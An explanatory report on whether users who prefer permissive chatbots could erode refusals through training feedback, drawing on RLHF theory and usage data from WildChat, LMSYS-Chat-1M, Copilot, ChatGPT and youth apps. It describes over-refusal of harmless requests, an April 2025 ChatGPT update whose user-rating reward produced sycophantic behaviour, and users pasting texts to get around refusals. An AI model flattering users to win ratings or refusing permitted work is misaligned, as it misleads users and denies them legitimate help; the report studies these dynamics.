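# Permissiveness-seeking chatbot users and feedback pressure against refusals

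## How could users' taste for a permissive chatbot change the chatbot?

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok refuse some requests, either fully or in part. Each developer has its own policy on what its chatbot should refuse, so one company's chatbot may grant a borderline request that another's refuses. A borderline request is one near the edge of what a policy allows, such as a request for erotic fiction or offensive humor.

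Some people, called permissiveness-seeking users, choose a chatbot or stay with one largely because it grants borderline requests. A common worry is that these users could make the chatbot more permissive through a feedback loop, in which a model shapes the data used to train its successor. A chatbot that refuses little would attract people who dislike refusals, the company would train its next model on their conversations and ratings, and that model would refuse even less.

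Suppose two companies launch chatbots, Alder and Birch, on the same day. Each starts with 100,000 users, 5,000 of whom would like erotic fiction. Alder declines to write it and Birch writes it. Over the next year, 4,000 of Alder's 5,000 move to Birch, and everyone else stays put. Birch now has 9,000 users who want erotic fiction and 95,000 who do not. If the 95,000 hold ten conversations a month each, and the 9,000 hold sixty each, fifty of them erotic, Birch's monthly log contains 1.49 million conversations, of which 450,000, or 30%, are erotic. About 9% of the users produce 36% of the traffic. Alder's log for the same month contains about 960,000 conversations and hardly any erotic requests, because the few interested users who stayed have learned not to ask.

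Birch's model is the same as it was on launch day, and only its log has changed. The log changed through self-selection, in which a product's behavior determines who uses it and therefore who appears in its data. The 9,000 are also power users, the few users who produce a large share of all conversations. If Birch's developer treats the log as a fair sample of what people want from a chatbot, it will learn from users attracted by Birch's leniency. Alder's log is misleading in the opposite direction. The people who minded its refusals have left, so the log contains few complaints about refusals.

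Chatbots on the real market differ in roughly this way. *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* (Thubron, 2026) contrasts Grok, known for its "Spicy" mode and looser guardrails, with ChatGPT, whose planned adult mode OpenAI put on indefinite hold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the mode in October 2025 as a way for verified adults to get erotica. As of early September 2026, the mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

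### How developers tune a chatbot

A chatbot begins as a base model, which has learned to continue text by predicting the next word across a huge collection of mostly web documents. This stage, called pre-training, does not produce a usable assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, describes a large base model from Meta that received an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied the right name, then continued with text about state governors, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties.

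Post-training turns the base model into something that answers questions. In the standard recipe, the developer first trains the model to predict a set of good example answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, called the reward model, which gives each answer a single number predicting how good it is. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

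Companies combine several such scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that when the company chooses its scores, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. It adds that the choice of scores and their relative weights shape the chatbot's behavior.

A little mathematics shows how a reward score could move refusals. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the chatbot drifts away from the model it started as. Lambert derives the ideal end point of training under such a penalty. Take a single request, and suppose for simplicity that every refusal of it earns one score and every compliant answer earns another. The derivation then implies:

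odds of refusing after training = odds before × exp((refusal score − compliance score) / β)

Here β is the weight on the drift penalty. A model that refuses a request nine times in ten starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of refusing. If the reward model scores refusals below compliance by an amount equal to β, the odds drop to about 3.3 to 1, a refusal rate of 77%. A gap of three times β lowers the rate to 31%, but a model that starts out refusing 999 times in 1,000 would still refuse about 98% of the time with that larger gap. Real training stops short of the ideal end point and mixes several scores, so these figures are only illustrative. They suggest that a steady bias against refusals would show up first on borderline requests, which the model already answered some of the time.

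### Where refusals come from

Chatbots learn much of their refusal behavior in post-training. Developers write guidelines on what to decline and include examples of refusals in the training data. Models can learn the wrong lesson from these examples. Lambert describes early chat models that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine computing task, because of the violent word.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) traces part of this problem to the wording of the training examples. Its experiments split the example answers used in safety training into a statement declining the request and a rationale explaining why. The stock declining statements taught models to react to superficial cues in a request. Training on the rationales alone reduced mistaken refusals and rarely made models less safe, but the experiments included no model above 80 billion parameters.

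Other refusals come from outside the trained model. The developer can put instructions in the system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's first message, and can run separate filters that intercept requests or answers. Retraining the chatbot on its users' conversations would leave both in place, but those conversations can also change the filters. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) says that conversations from consenting users will help make the company's systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. A conversation is flagged when an automatic classifier labels it sexual, hateful, violent or otherwise unsafe.

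Whether fewer refusals would be bad depends on which ones disappear. A correct refusal declines a request that the developer's policy says to decline. A false refusal, or over-refusal, declines a request that the policy allows, as with the Linux process. Because both terms depend on the policy, Alder's refusal to write erotic fiction is correct, but the same refusal from Birch would be false. If OpenAI launched its adult mode, some of ChatGPT's correct refusals to verified adults would become false. User pressure that removes only false refusals improves the chatbot. The worry is that it could also remove correct ones, and a thumbs-down doesn't show which kind of refusal the user received.

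### Three routes from users back into the model

Most directly, a developer can use the conversations themselves as training examples. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, with Anthropic announcing its switch from opt-in to opt-out in August 2025. The companies typically exclude business customers' data, which removes a large body of workplace use from the training pool and leaves a higher proportion of private use. Opt-outs may have the opposite effect, because people with embarrassing material in their history have more reason than most to use them, though the policies cannot show whether they do.

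Training a chatbot on its raw conversation logs does little to change its refusals, because the model mostly learns to do what it already did. Birch's successor would go on writing erotic fiction and declining whatever Birch declined. The logs reduce refusals only if something skews the training toward compliance. For instance, the developer might keep only the conversations that users liked, or the large number of granted sexual requests might teach the model to grant similar ones. Privacy policies contain almost no information about this stage.

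Using user feedback as a reward provides that tilt directly. User feedback is any signal from a user that a developer treats as a judgment on a response, such as a thumbs-up, an emoji, a follow-up message or a return visit the next day. Lambert also includes regenerating the answer and closing the tab. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from Meta's assistant would receive a heart emoji from users. They then used its score, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety, to train a chatbot. OpenAI did something similar in a full-scale product when an April 2025 update to ChatGPT introduced a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believes this signal helped weaken the influence of its primary reward signal.

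A privacy policy that doesn't mention user feedback is also weak evidence that a company doesn't train on it. King and colleagues coded companies' policies as they stood in May 2025, and only Anthropic's and Google's listed user feedback as a source of training data. OpenAI's did not specify whether feedback was used, but that same month OpenAI published its account of using thumbs data.

Usage metrics can also determine which version of a chatbot reaches the public, even without training on user data. In an A/B test, a small random group of users gets a candidate model while the others keep the current version. OpenAI compares the two on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some of its expert testers felt that the April 2025 candidate was slightly off, but the company launched it because users had responded well, then began rolling it back three days after completing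 the launch. Han and colleagues suggest that their heart-predicting score could also help screen releases, alongside checks on safety and other qualities.

Release decisions can reflect the loss of users, which the other two routes miss. In the invented example, Alder's log contains few complaints about refusals, but a chart of its monthly users shows the loss of 4,000 people. An executive who reads that chart may loosen the policy even if no conversation enters the training data. An A/B test also samples whoever uses the product at the time, so the 9,000 are among the users who judge a candidate for Birch.

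### The chain from choice to training and back

Put together, the claim needs six things to be true:

1. Permissive behavior attracts permissiveness-seeking users.
2. Those users produce a large share of the logged conversations.
3. Their feedback counts against refusals.
4. Training passes this pressure on to the next model uncorrected.
5. The next model refuses less.
6. Weaker refusals attract more such users, and the cycle repeats.

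Any of these steps can fail. People may choose a chatbot for its price or its coding skill and hardly notice what it declines. Permissiveness-seeking users may be vocal but few, which researchers can examine using large public collections of real chatbot conversations. Developers can correct for the pressure, as Han and colleagues did by keeping a separate reward for safety. Even if every step occurs, each may be so weak that the effect fades after a round or two of retraining.

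A drop in refusals alone is also weak evidence for the chain, because developers loosen their chatbots on purpose. Lambert reports that over-refusal has become less prominent as the industry has settled on a narrower set of harms, and he describes deliberate changes to the training data as the accepted remedy. Altman's adult mode was also a decision by the company's leadership. Such decisions may be made for commercial appeal, so users' tastes could still influence them, but openly, through a business plan.

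Pressure against refusals could also come from ordinary users, without any self-selection. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from users' follow-up messages in a public collection of chatbot conversations. They found that people often respond negatively even when the model has correctly refused a sensitive request. At Meta, the heart-predicting model sometimes penalized valid refusals, partly because of how its training data was labeled. Han and colleagues labeled each reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, so a refusal that the user accepted without complaint got the same label as a bad answer.

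Neither result depends on who the users were. The third, fourth and fifth steps of the chain could therefore weaken refusals even in a chatbot whose users are entirely typical. Self-selection by people who came for the erotic fiction adds more refused requests and more annoyed users to the log, and it allows the effect to renew itself with each new model. To detect that contribution, a researcher would have to compare the feedback of permissiveness-seeking users with everyone else's, or retrain the reward model without their feedback and see how much its scores for refusals change.

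## How much of the public chat logs is sexual or borderline?

AI companies publish little about how many of their users' requests are sexual or otherwise borderline. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) note in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic content, and suggest that the companies may have folded it into a broader category such as content creation. Outside researchers therefore rely mostly on two public collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Roughly 3% to 12% of those conversations contain sexual material, depending on the collection and the counting method. Borderline requests overall are much harder to count, because the available tools detect only unsafe content.

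### How researchers collected the conversations

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Visitors did not need an account, but they had to accept a page of terms and then confirm in a second window that their data might be published. Between April 9, 2023 and May 1, 2024, the researchers collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, with about 2.6 million turns, each consisting of a user's message and the chatbot's reply.

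*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from 210,479 IP addresses, collected between April and August 2023 on a website that offered 25 open and proprietary models. The site was free and required no registration, and visitors consented to the release of their conversations by accepting its terms of use. They could chat with one model or compare two side by side, and in one mode the site picked the two models at random and hid their names. Nearly half of the conversations were with a version of Vicuna, an open model that the site offered by default.

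Neither group of visitors is a random sample of chatbot users. Zhao and colleagues suspect that many of their visitors worked in IT, and they note that people had shared the link on several Reddit forums. They also warn that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site that required registration. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) suggest that people may also have used WildChat because it let them make disallowed requests without risking an OpenAI ban on their IP address. Gupta and colleagues add that the service was free, lacked the usual usage limits, and may have drawn people from countries that ban ChatGPT.

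WildChat therefore probably contains more sexual material than ChatGPT's own logs from the same period. Self-selection would explain the difference, since both WildChat chatbots ran on OpenAI models. The direction of the bias is less clear for LMSYS-Chat-1M. Many of its visitors came to compare models, and Gupta and colleagues think the game-like setting probably changed what people typed.

### Flagged turns in WildChat

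Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic classifiers over every turn. OpenAI's moderation tool scores messages for sexual content, harassment, hate, self-harm and violence. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, has categories for insults, obscenity, threats, attacks on a person's identity and explicit sexual content. The moderation tool flagged 6.05% of users' messages and Detoxify flagged 8.12%. At least one flagged 10.46%, and both flagged 3.73%, which is just over a third of the messages that either one flagged.

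Zhao and colleagues checked examples that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic. This suggests that the tools disagree more because they miss real cases than because they raise false alarms.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by trapping animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. The same method gives a rough estimate of the share of messages that are unsafe. Detoxify flagged 62% of the messages that the moderation tool flagged. If it also caught 62% of all unsafe messages, the 8.12% it flagged overall would imply a true share of about 13%. This assumes that the tools miss messages independently of each other. They probably miss many of the same ones, which would make the true share higher, while any false alarms would make it lower.

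Most of the flagged material is sexual, but the paper gives two figures that do not match. In the main text, sexual content makes up 88.51% of the user messages that the moderation tool flagged, or about 5.4% of all user messages. An appendix table gives 5.93% for sexual content in WildChat, which would be 98% of the flagged messages. The table does not specify whether it counts users' messages or replies, but it cannot count replies alone, because the tool flagged only 5.18% of those.

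The lower figure is more plausible. The same table gives 0.79% for violence and 0.70% for harassment. If 98% of the flagged messages were sexual, just 0.12% or so of all messages could be flagged only for something else, so nearly every violent or harassing message would also have to be sexual. Either way, the tool classified about one user message in eighteen as sexual.

The share of replies flagged depends on the model as well as its users. In April and May 2023, the classifiers flagged replies more often than users' messages. The rate for replies fell sharply after June, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an OpenAI model update on June 27. Users' messages are therefore better evidence of what people wanted.

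Some users were determined enough to paste in text written to get around refusals. Zhao and colleagues searched for the seven most prominent of these texts circulating online and found 9,845 occurrences, fewer than one for every hundred conversations. The count leaves out people who wrote their own text or simply asked, so it covers only a small part of the demand for content that OpenAI's models refused.

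Other collections have much lower rates of flagged messages. In ShareGPT, which consists of conversations users chose to share, the moderation tool flagged 0.16% of user messages. People rarely have a reason to share an erotic conversation, so this low figure may reflect embarrassment more than a lack of interest. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that ShareGPT contains far more coding and requests for explanation than WildChat, which they also attribute to what users choose to share. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zhao and colleagues report that 3.08% of user messages were flagged, but they used a random sample of only 1,000 examples, so the figure is based on only a few dozen flagged messages.

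### Flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M

Zheng and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the whole collection and treated a conversation as unsafe if the tool flagged any message in it, whether from the user or the model. The tool flagged 54,427 conversations, or 5.4%. Of these, 33,968 were flagged for sexual content (3.4% of the collection), 21,167 for harassment, 9,499 for violence, 3,591 for hate and 863 for self-harm. Some conversations were counted in several categories.

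Harassment is far more common relative to sexual content in LMSYS-Chat-1M than in WildChat. LMSYS-Chat-1M has about six conversations with harassment for every ten with sexual content, while the WildChat appendix has roughly one flag for harassment for every eight for sexual content. Visitors who came to compare models may have tried to provoke them more often. Some of the open models on the site also had little safety training, so part of the harassment may have come from the models. We cannot tell these explanations apart from a count that includes both sides of a conversation.

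The 5.4% is probably too low, because the moderation tool missed many unsafe messages. Zheng and colleagues selected 110 messages that an earlier version of the tool had not flagged, most of them toxic, and labeled them by hand. On these messages, a newer version of the tool scored 0.36, where 1 is perfect, while GPT-4 scored 0.71. Because the test used only messages the earlier version had not flagged, its results can't be used to estimate what fraction of all unsafe messages the tool missed.

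The researchers also grouped conversations by topic. They randomly sampled 100,000 English conversations, discarded prompts shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536, and used an algorithm to sort the remaining prompts into 20 clusters by similarity. GPT-4 then summarized the central topic of each cluster. Three clusters were about unsafe topics and five were about coding and software.

The sizes of these clusters are not reliable estimates of shares of ordinary use. Zheng and colleagues found that two clusters contained many near-identical prompts, which somebody may have submitted in bulk with a script, and they left removing duplicates to future work. The length limit may also have excluded some role-play, since a prompt that sets up a detailed scene can easily exceed 1,536 characters.

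### Erotic fiction and role-play

Gupta and colleagues used a language model to estimate what users were trying to do, which classifiers that flag unsafe words cannot show. From the 573,453 English conversations in WildChat, they removed those containing terms that usually signal non-fiction, such as "python" or "cover letter". They then gave OpenAI's o4-mini the first three exchanges of each remaining conversation and asked it whether the user wanted fiction, fan fiction or sexually explicit content.

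The model labeled 195,271 conversations (34%) as fiction and 57,724 (10%) as explicit. The explicit label covered heavy innuendo as well as direct sexual content, and it applied even when the chatbot declined, so it measures demand better than any count based on replies. Under the original WildChat labels, 17% of conversations are toxic, meaning that at least one of two classifiers flagged at least one turn.

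To test the labels, the three researchers read 300 random conversations themselves. When o4-mini called a conversation explicit, it was right 84% of the time, but it found only 69% of the conversations that the researchers considered explicit. Both errors can be corrected for:

corrected share = 10.1% × 0.84 / 0.69 ≈ 12%

A random sample of 300 would contain only about three dozen explicit conversations, so the corrected share could be off by a few points either way. The correction is probably in the right direction, though, and Gupta and colleagues also conclude that they probably undercounted.

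About 90% of the explicit conversations were also fiction, so the sexual material in WildChat consists mostly of stories and role-play, the kind of request on which developers' policies differ most visibly. The model labeled only 27% of the fiction as explicit. A few heavy users produced much of the fiction, so these percentages describe the log better than they describe its typical user.

The flagged conversations outnumber those labeled explicit by about 37,000, so at least 39% of the flagged ones have no explicit label. Some of these are explicit conversations that o4-mini missed. Others presumably contain violence or insults, including in stories.

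Mireshghallah and colleagues used WildChat to study what private information people reveal to chatbots. They counted sexual content as a sensitive topic because it could embarrass or harm users if it became public. They sampled 5,000 English conversations, at most one per IP address, and had GPT-4 label the user's task and any sensitive topics. Almost 15% of the conversations touched on a sensitive topic that ordinary detectors of names and addresses do not look for, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

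Erotic content appeared most often in story writing, role-play and attempts to get around refusals. Most of the story requests were sexually explicit, connected to an existing fandom, or both, and users often made them repeatedly. Mireshghallah and colleagues argue that much earlier research had ignored or played down these stories. They checked 20 positive labels for each topic and found that GPT-4 was right 87% of the time on average. That check measures false positives, but not how many sexual conversations GPT-4 missed.

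The Washington Post's 2024 analysis of WildChat put sexual content at 7% of conversations, according to VICE. The analysis, excerpted in beSpacific's *What do people really ask chatbots?*, began with nearly 200,000 English conversations and narrowed them to nearly 40,000. Willison, in *What do people really ask chatbots?*, reports that the newspaper sorted a random sample of 458 into categories, of which 21% were creative writing and role-play and 18% were homework help. If the 7% figure comes from the same sample, it is based on about 32 conversations, and chance alone could move it anywhere between about 5% and 9%.

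### Why the figures differ

| Count | Collection | What counts | Sexual | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | WildChat, 68 languages | A user message that OpenAI's tool flags | 5.4% to 5.9% | 6.05% |
| Zheng and colleagues | LMSYS-Chat-1M, all languages | A conversation with any message that OpenAI's tool flags | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| Gupta and colleagues | WildChat, English only | A conversation whose first three exchanges include an erotic request; for "all flagged", any turn that either tool flags | 10%, or about 12% corrected | 17% |
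| The Washington Post | WildChat, English only | A conversation seeking sexual content | 7% | not reported |

Much of the spread comes from studies counting different units, such as conversations or turns. Suppose a log holds nine single-turn conversations about homework and one erotic role-play of eleven turns. Sexual content makes up 10% of the conversations and 55% of the turns. If the log instead held ten conversations of five turns, each with one risqué remark, the share would be 100% of conversations and 20% of turns. Which unit matters depends on the training method. A developer who trains a reward model on ratings of single replies would care about the share of rated turns, which none of these studies measures.

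The choice of classifier matters about as much. Gupta and colleagues' 17% combines two tools that often disagree, while the LMSYS figure uses only one. Two methods can also produce similar totals while flagging different conversations. Gupta and colleagues first searched for words such as "story" and "scene" and found 200,334 conversations, or 35%, close to the 34% that o4-mini later classified as fiction, but the two methods overlapped by only about half.

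The studies also include different languages. In WildChat, 53% of turns are in English and another quarter are in Chinese or Russian. The 10% and 7% figures cover only English, so they could differ from the all-language figures even if the classifiers were perfect. The classifiers may also be less accurate in some languages.

A mirror of the dataset card for WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release, lists 4,743,336 conversations in the full version and 3,199,860 in the version without toxic content. The smaller version therefore leaves out 1,543,476 conversations, or about 33%, but the share that is actually unsafe may differ. If the publishers applied the same rule as in the first release, one false alarm in a single reply would be enough to exclude a long and otherwise harmless conversation. The excluded conversations also mix sexual content with insults and threats, and a handful of prolific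 users could account for a large part of them.

These figures count requests or messages, not permissiveness-seeking users. Someone who asks for one erotic story may have come for homework help, and someone who came for erotic stories may also ask for recipes. The logs don't record why either person chose the service. Even in a collection that probably attracted sexual requests, their share was 10% or 12%, well below the 30% in Birch's invented log. A developer training on this traffic would still encounter such requests often.

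### Edgy humor

The evidence on offensive jokes is much weaker than the evidence on sexual content. OpenAI's moderation tool has no category for humor. In WildChat, it flagged hate in 0.14% of turns and harassment in 0.70%, and some of those turns may be offensive jokes. Detoxify marked insults in 2.80% of turns and obscenity in 2.95%, but an insult could be a joke, a line for the villain of a story, or a user swearing at the chatbot after a bad answer. A classifier that reacts to hostile language may also miss a joke that demeans a group in polite words.

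Studies that label conversations by purpose do not fill the gap. Mireshghallah and colleagues' list of 21 tasks includes poems, role-play and general chitchat but not jokes, and Gupta and colleagues labeled only fiction, fan fiction and explicit content. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of story writing in WildChat, describes prompts that fall between body humor and eroticism and are hard to annotate or moderate.

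Researchers could estimate how common edgy humor is by reading a random sample of conversations. If 2% of conversations asked for offensive jokes, they would need to read about 750 to estimate that share to within one percentage point. Getting readers to agree on what counts as offensive would be harder. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, the three researchers in the fiction study scored 0.90 on whether a conversation asked for fiction and 0.80 on whether it was sexually explicit. Readers would probably agree less on whether a joke goes too far.

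## Who produces that traffic, and does it resemble ordinary use?

About a tenth of WildChat's English conversations are sexually explicit. The share of users who came for erotica may be smaller, because a few people who return every day can produce a large share of the conversations, even if thousands of others used the chatbot only once.

### A few users write most of the fiction

Gupta and colleagues found that 2% of the people who asked for fiction in WildChat produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. They estimate that about 10,000 people asked for fiction, which implies that roughly 200 of them held more than 156,000 of these conversations, or nearly 800 each. The rest averaged fewer than four. When the researchers kept only one conversation per user, fiction's share of the English log fell from 34% to 7.1%.

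The prolific users also repeated their opening prompts more often. Among people with at least two fiction conversations, 42% of a typical user's opening prompts were copies or near-copies of that user's earlier ones. The rate was 69% for the top 2% of these users and 85% for the ten most prolific. One person started nearly the same fan-fiction story thousands of times over several months. Removing near-duplicate prompts before training would therefore greatly reduce these users' influence, even if the developer didn't know who they were.

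These restarts are also hard to interpret as feedback. Gupta and colleagues suspect that many users enjoy reading endless variations of one story, but they also saw signs that people restarted until they got a version they liked. A developer who counted every restart as a complaint would misread the users who just wanted another variation.

For explicit content, the study's main text gives only the share of conversations, with no figure per user. A rough estimate is possible if we assume that explicit requests are as concentrated among heavy users as fiction in general:

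estimated share per user = 10.1% × 7.1 / 34 ≈ 2%

The true share could be higher if erotic stories are spread across more people than other fiction. But explicit stories are a subset of fiction, so their share cannot exceed 7.1% when counting one conversation per user. Explicit conversations that are not fiction, about 1% of the English log, would add to that.

An invented example shows how much such figures can differ. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users in a year, of whom 980 hold five conversations each and 20 hold 255 each, for a total of 10,000 conversations. Four of the 20 write only erotic stories, and 50 of the 980 ask for one each.

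| Way of counting | Calculation | Explicit share |
|---|---|---|
| Every conversation | (4 × 255 + 50) / 10,000 | 10.7% |
| One random conversation per user | (4 + 50 × 1/5) / 1,000 | 1.4% |
| Users who ever asked | (4 + 50) / 1,000 | 5.4% |

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. If the developer trains on a random sample of conversations, the first figure applies, and 95% of the erotic material comes from four people. A reward model trained on their reactions would learn those four people's tastes. If the developer caps how many conversations it takes from each user, the share moves toward the second figure.

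The first figure is also sensitive to individual users. If one of the four had never found the site, the explicit share would have been 8.4%. WildChat is much larger, but a couple of hundred people wrote most of its fiction, so its percentages depend more on who happened to use it than you would expect from a million conversations.

### Why IP addresses are a poor count of people

WildChat had no accounts, so researchers identify users by a scrambled version of their IP address, the number that identifies a device or network on the internet. A person who uses the chatbot at home, in a café and at a library appears as three users, which makes heavy use look less concentrated than it is. Students on one university network may appear as a single user, which has the opposite effect.

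Gupta and colleagues tried to correct the first error. When two addresses from the same state or region sent very similar opening prompts, the researchers treated them as one person, which reduced 12,947 addresses to 10,082 estimated users. They acknowledge that this can merge strangers who pasted in the same popular template. The method also can't link one person's addresses when their opening prompts ask for different stories.

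Automated traffic is a bigger problem in the later release, WildChat-4.8M. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that 39% of its conversations were templated, meaning that they shared their first 500 characters with at least 99 others. The most common template, with 200,698 conversations, set up a chatbot persona for a group chat connected to an online game. Others were used to get descriptions of films in Russian or to check whether a text was a job advertisement. These look like programs using the free chatbot as a back end, and one such program may relay messages from many people or from none.

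The number of conversations per address also fell, from about five in the first WildChat release to fewer than two in the data that Hicke and Tomlinson started from. Later visitors may have come back less often, but programs that send requests through many addresses would produce the same pattern. If such programs are the cause, taking one conversation per address would no longer be a useful correction, because a single script could count as thousands of people.

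The first release is probably less affected by this, because it ends in May 2024 and nine of the ten most common templates appeared mainly in bursts after September 2024. The exception, a template for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, accounts for 145,547 conversations.

### How WildChat compares with Bing Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson, working at Microsoft Research, had access to mainstream chatbot logs with better user identification than outside researchers usually get. They studied 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, identified through account logins and browser cookies. They sampled about 250 people for each number of active days, from one day up to fifty or more, so that the rare heavy users would be well represented. A language model then labeled each conversation with one of nine purposes and one of thirty subject areas.

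Heavy Copilot users held more conversations per day than light users, wrote longer sentences, and did more programming and writing. These differences were there from their first conversations, and individual habits changed little afterward.

The researchers measured how far WildChat's mix of subjects was from Copilot's, on a scale where 0 means identical. WildChat users as a whole scored 0.28 against light Copilot users (active on 1 to 10 days) and 0.19 against heavy ones (active on 26 or more). For purposes, the distances were 0.34 and 0.26. WildChat therefore looks more like heavy Copilot users than light ones, but it isn't especially close to either. The table gives three of the thirty subject areas.

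| Subject of conversation | Copilot, light users | Copilot, heavy users | WildChat, light users | WildChat, heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 14.9% |
| Adult | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

WildChat stands out most for how much creative writing its users do. Even its light users did it more than three times as often as heavy Copilot users. Some of the difference may come from the Midjourney template, since a classifier could reasonably label an image prompt as creative writing.

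The filtering probably explains why the last two columns seem to contradict the fiction study, with creative writing becoming less common among WildChat's heavy users. Hicke and Tomlinson tried to exclude shared networks by dropping every address that had more than 161 conversations or appeared in too many countries, states or languages. This removed only 3,099 addresses but 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. The most prolific fiction writers averaged nearly 800 conversations, so the filter would have removed most of those who kept a single address.

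The adult row is a poor substitute for the missing per-user figure for explicit content. The label covers pornographic material, but each conversation gets only one label, so an erotic story could easily be counted as creative writing. More importantly, the starting data held about 3.2 million conversations, which matches the size of the WildChat-4.8M version that leaves out toxic content. If the data came from that version, most of the explicit conversations were removed before classification.

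The Copilot figures in the row don't have that problem, though they share the labeling one. Adult conversations made up 0.6% of light users' activity and 0.2% of heavy users'. On this product, at least, that is the opposite of what we would expect if a small core of heavy users came for erotic content. However, Bing Copilot was attached to a search engine, and about half of requests were for simple factual information, so people who wanted erotic role-play had little reason to keep using it.

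### What OpenAI reports about ChatGPT

The largest company study is consistent with the Copilot data. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025, drew one message from each, and had a language model assign it to one of 24 categories. Games and role-play, a category that explicitly includes requests that ChatGPT act as a girlfriend, accounted for 0.4% of messages.

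Erotic stories would presumably fall under fiction, which has its own category. The paper's text gives no percentage for fiction, but its other figures set an upper limit. Two-thirds of writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, translate, summarize or argue something, and fiction was the smaller of the two remaining categories, so it was at most about a sixth of writing. Writing fell from 36% of all messages to 24% over the year studied, so fiction was at most 4% to 6% of all messages. That is far below the 34% of English conversations in WildChat, and close to the 7.1% left after counting each WildChat user once.

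Consumers sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so a 0.4% share for games and role-play is roughly 10 million messages a day. A developer could easily find examples of role-play in that traffic, but the question is how heavily they would weigh against everything else.

There are several reasons to think that 0.4% is too low as a measure of what people do. Chatterji and colleagues excluded:

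- users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages
- users who gave their age as under 18
- people who used ChatGPT without logging in
- conversations that users had deleted
- accounts that had been banned or deactivated

These exclusions probably remove sexual role-play more often than other kinds of use. The sample also included only one message from each conversation, so a role-play of eighty messages counted as much as a single question about the weather. Role-play could therefore make up a larger share of all messages than of this sample.

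The figure may be less distorted, though, as a measure of what might reach the next model. Opted-out conversations are supposed to stay out of training, so excluding them makes the sample more like the training pool. The same may be true of deleted conversations and banned accounts, depending on the company's internal rules.

None of OpenAI's 24 categories is for sexual content, so any erotic use must be counted under broader headings, as Gupta and colleagues suspected. A few percent of messages could be erotic without this showing in the category totals, but not anything like the 30% in Birch's invented log. If a third of ChatGPT's messages were erotic stories, fiction could not be the smallest part of writing.

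Some of the difference between ChatGPT and WildChat may come from timing. WildChat's collection began in April 2023, when ChatGPT's users were a much narrower group. Among active users with recognizably gendered first names, about 80% had masculine names in the months after ChatGPT's launch, compared with 48% by June 2025.

Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifiers on WildChat and released labels for 100,000 of its messages. Anyone could compare the role-play and fiction shares in those labels with ChatGPT's, measured the same way. Any remaining difference would have to come from the users, the product or the exclusions.

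### Teenagers and companion apps

General-purpose assistants are only part of the market. Character.AI, where people talk to invented or famous characters, has more than 20 million monthly users, according to Gupta and colleagues, and over half of them are from the two youngest generations. A study of mobile apps gives some idea of how people use such products, but it covers only minors.

*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) analyzed what 3,363 American children and teenagers typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. Their parents had installed Aura, a paid monitoring app, and its optional keyboard, which recorded keystrokes. The researchers grouped the text by user, app and day, and had a language model check each of the 42,355 resulting app-days for eleven themes. They took ages from the birth years that parents entered, and warn that the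 youngest users' ages are probably often wrong.

Participants used a chatbot as a practical tool, such as for homework, on 62% of app-days. Sexual role-play appeared on 15% of app-days, and 16% of users engaged in it at least once. It was concentrated among frequent users, as the 544 people involved averaged about 12 such days each, while the typical participant had only four app-days of any kind. Nearly as many users (527) asked for sexual information or images, but they averaged fewer than three such days each.

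Participants mostly used general-purpose apps such as ChatGPT as tools, and companion apps such as Character.AI, PolyBuzz and CHAI for role-play, including violent and sexual scenes. Days with violence or sexual role-play had the highest word counts, so these themes would make up a larger share of a log's text than of the days it covers.

Maheux and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, because parents who pay for monitoring supervise their children more than most. The figures could also be too high, since some parents may have bought the app because they were already worried about what their child was doing online. The data contains only what users typed, so it can't show whether a chatbot played along, refused or started the scene itself. It also omits chatbots built into social apps such as Snapchat.

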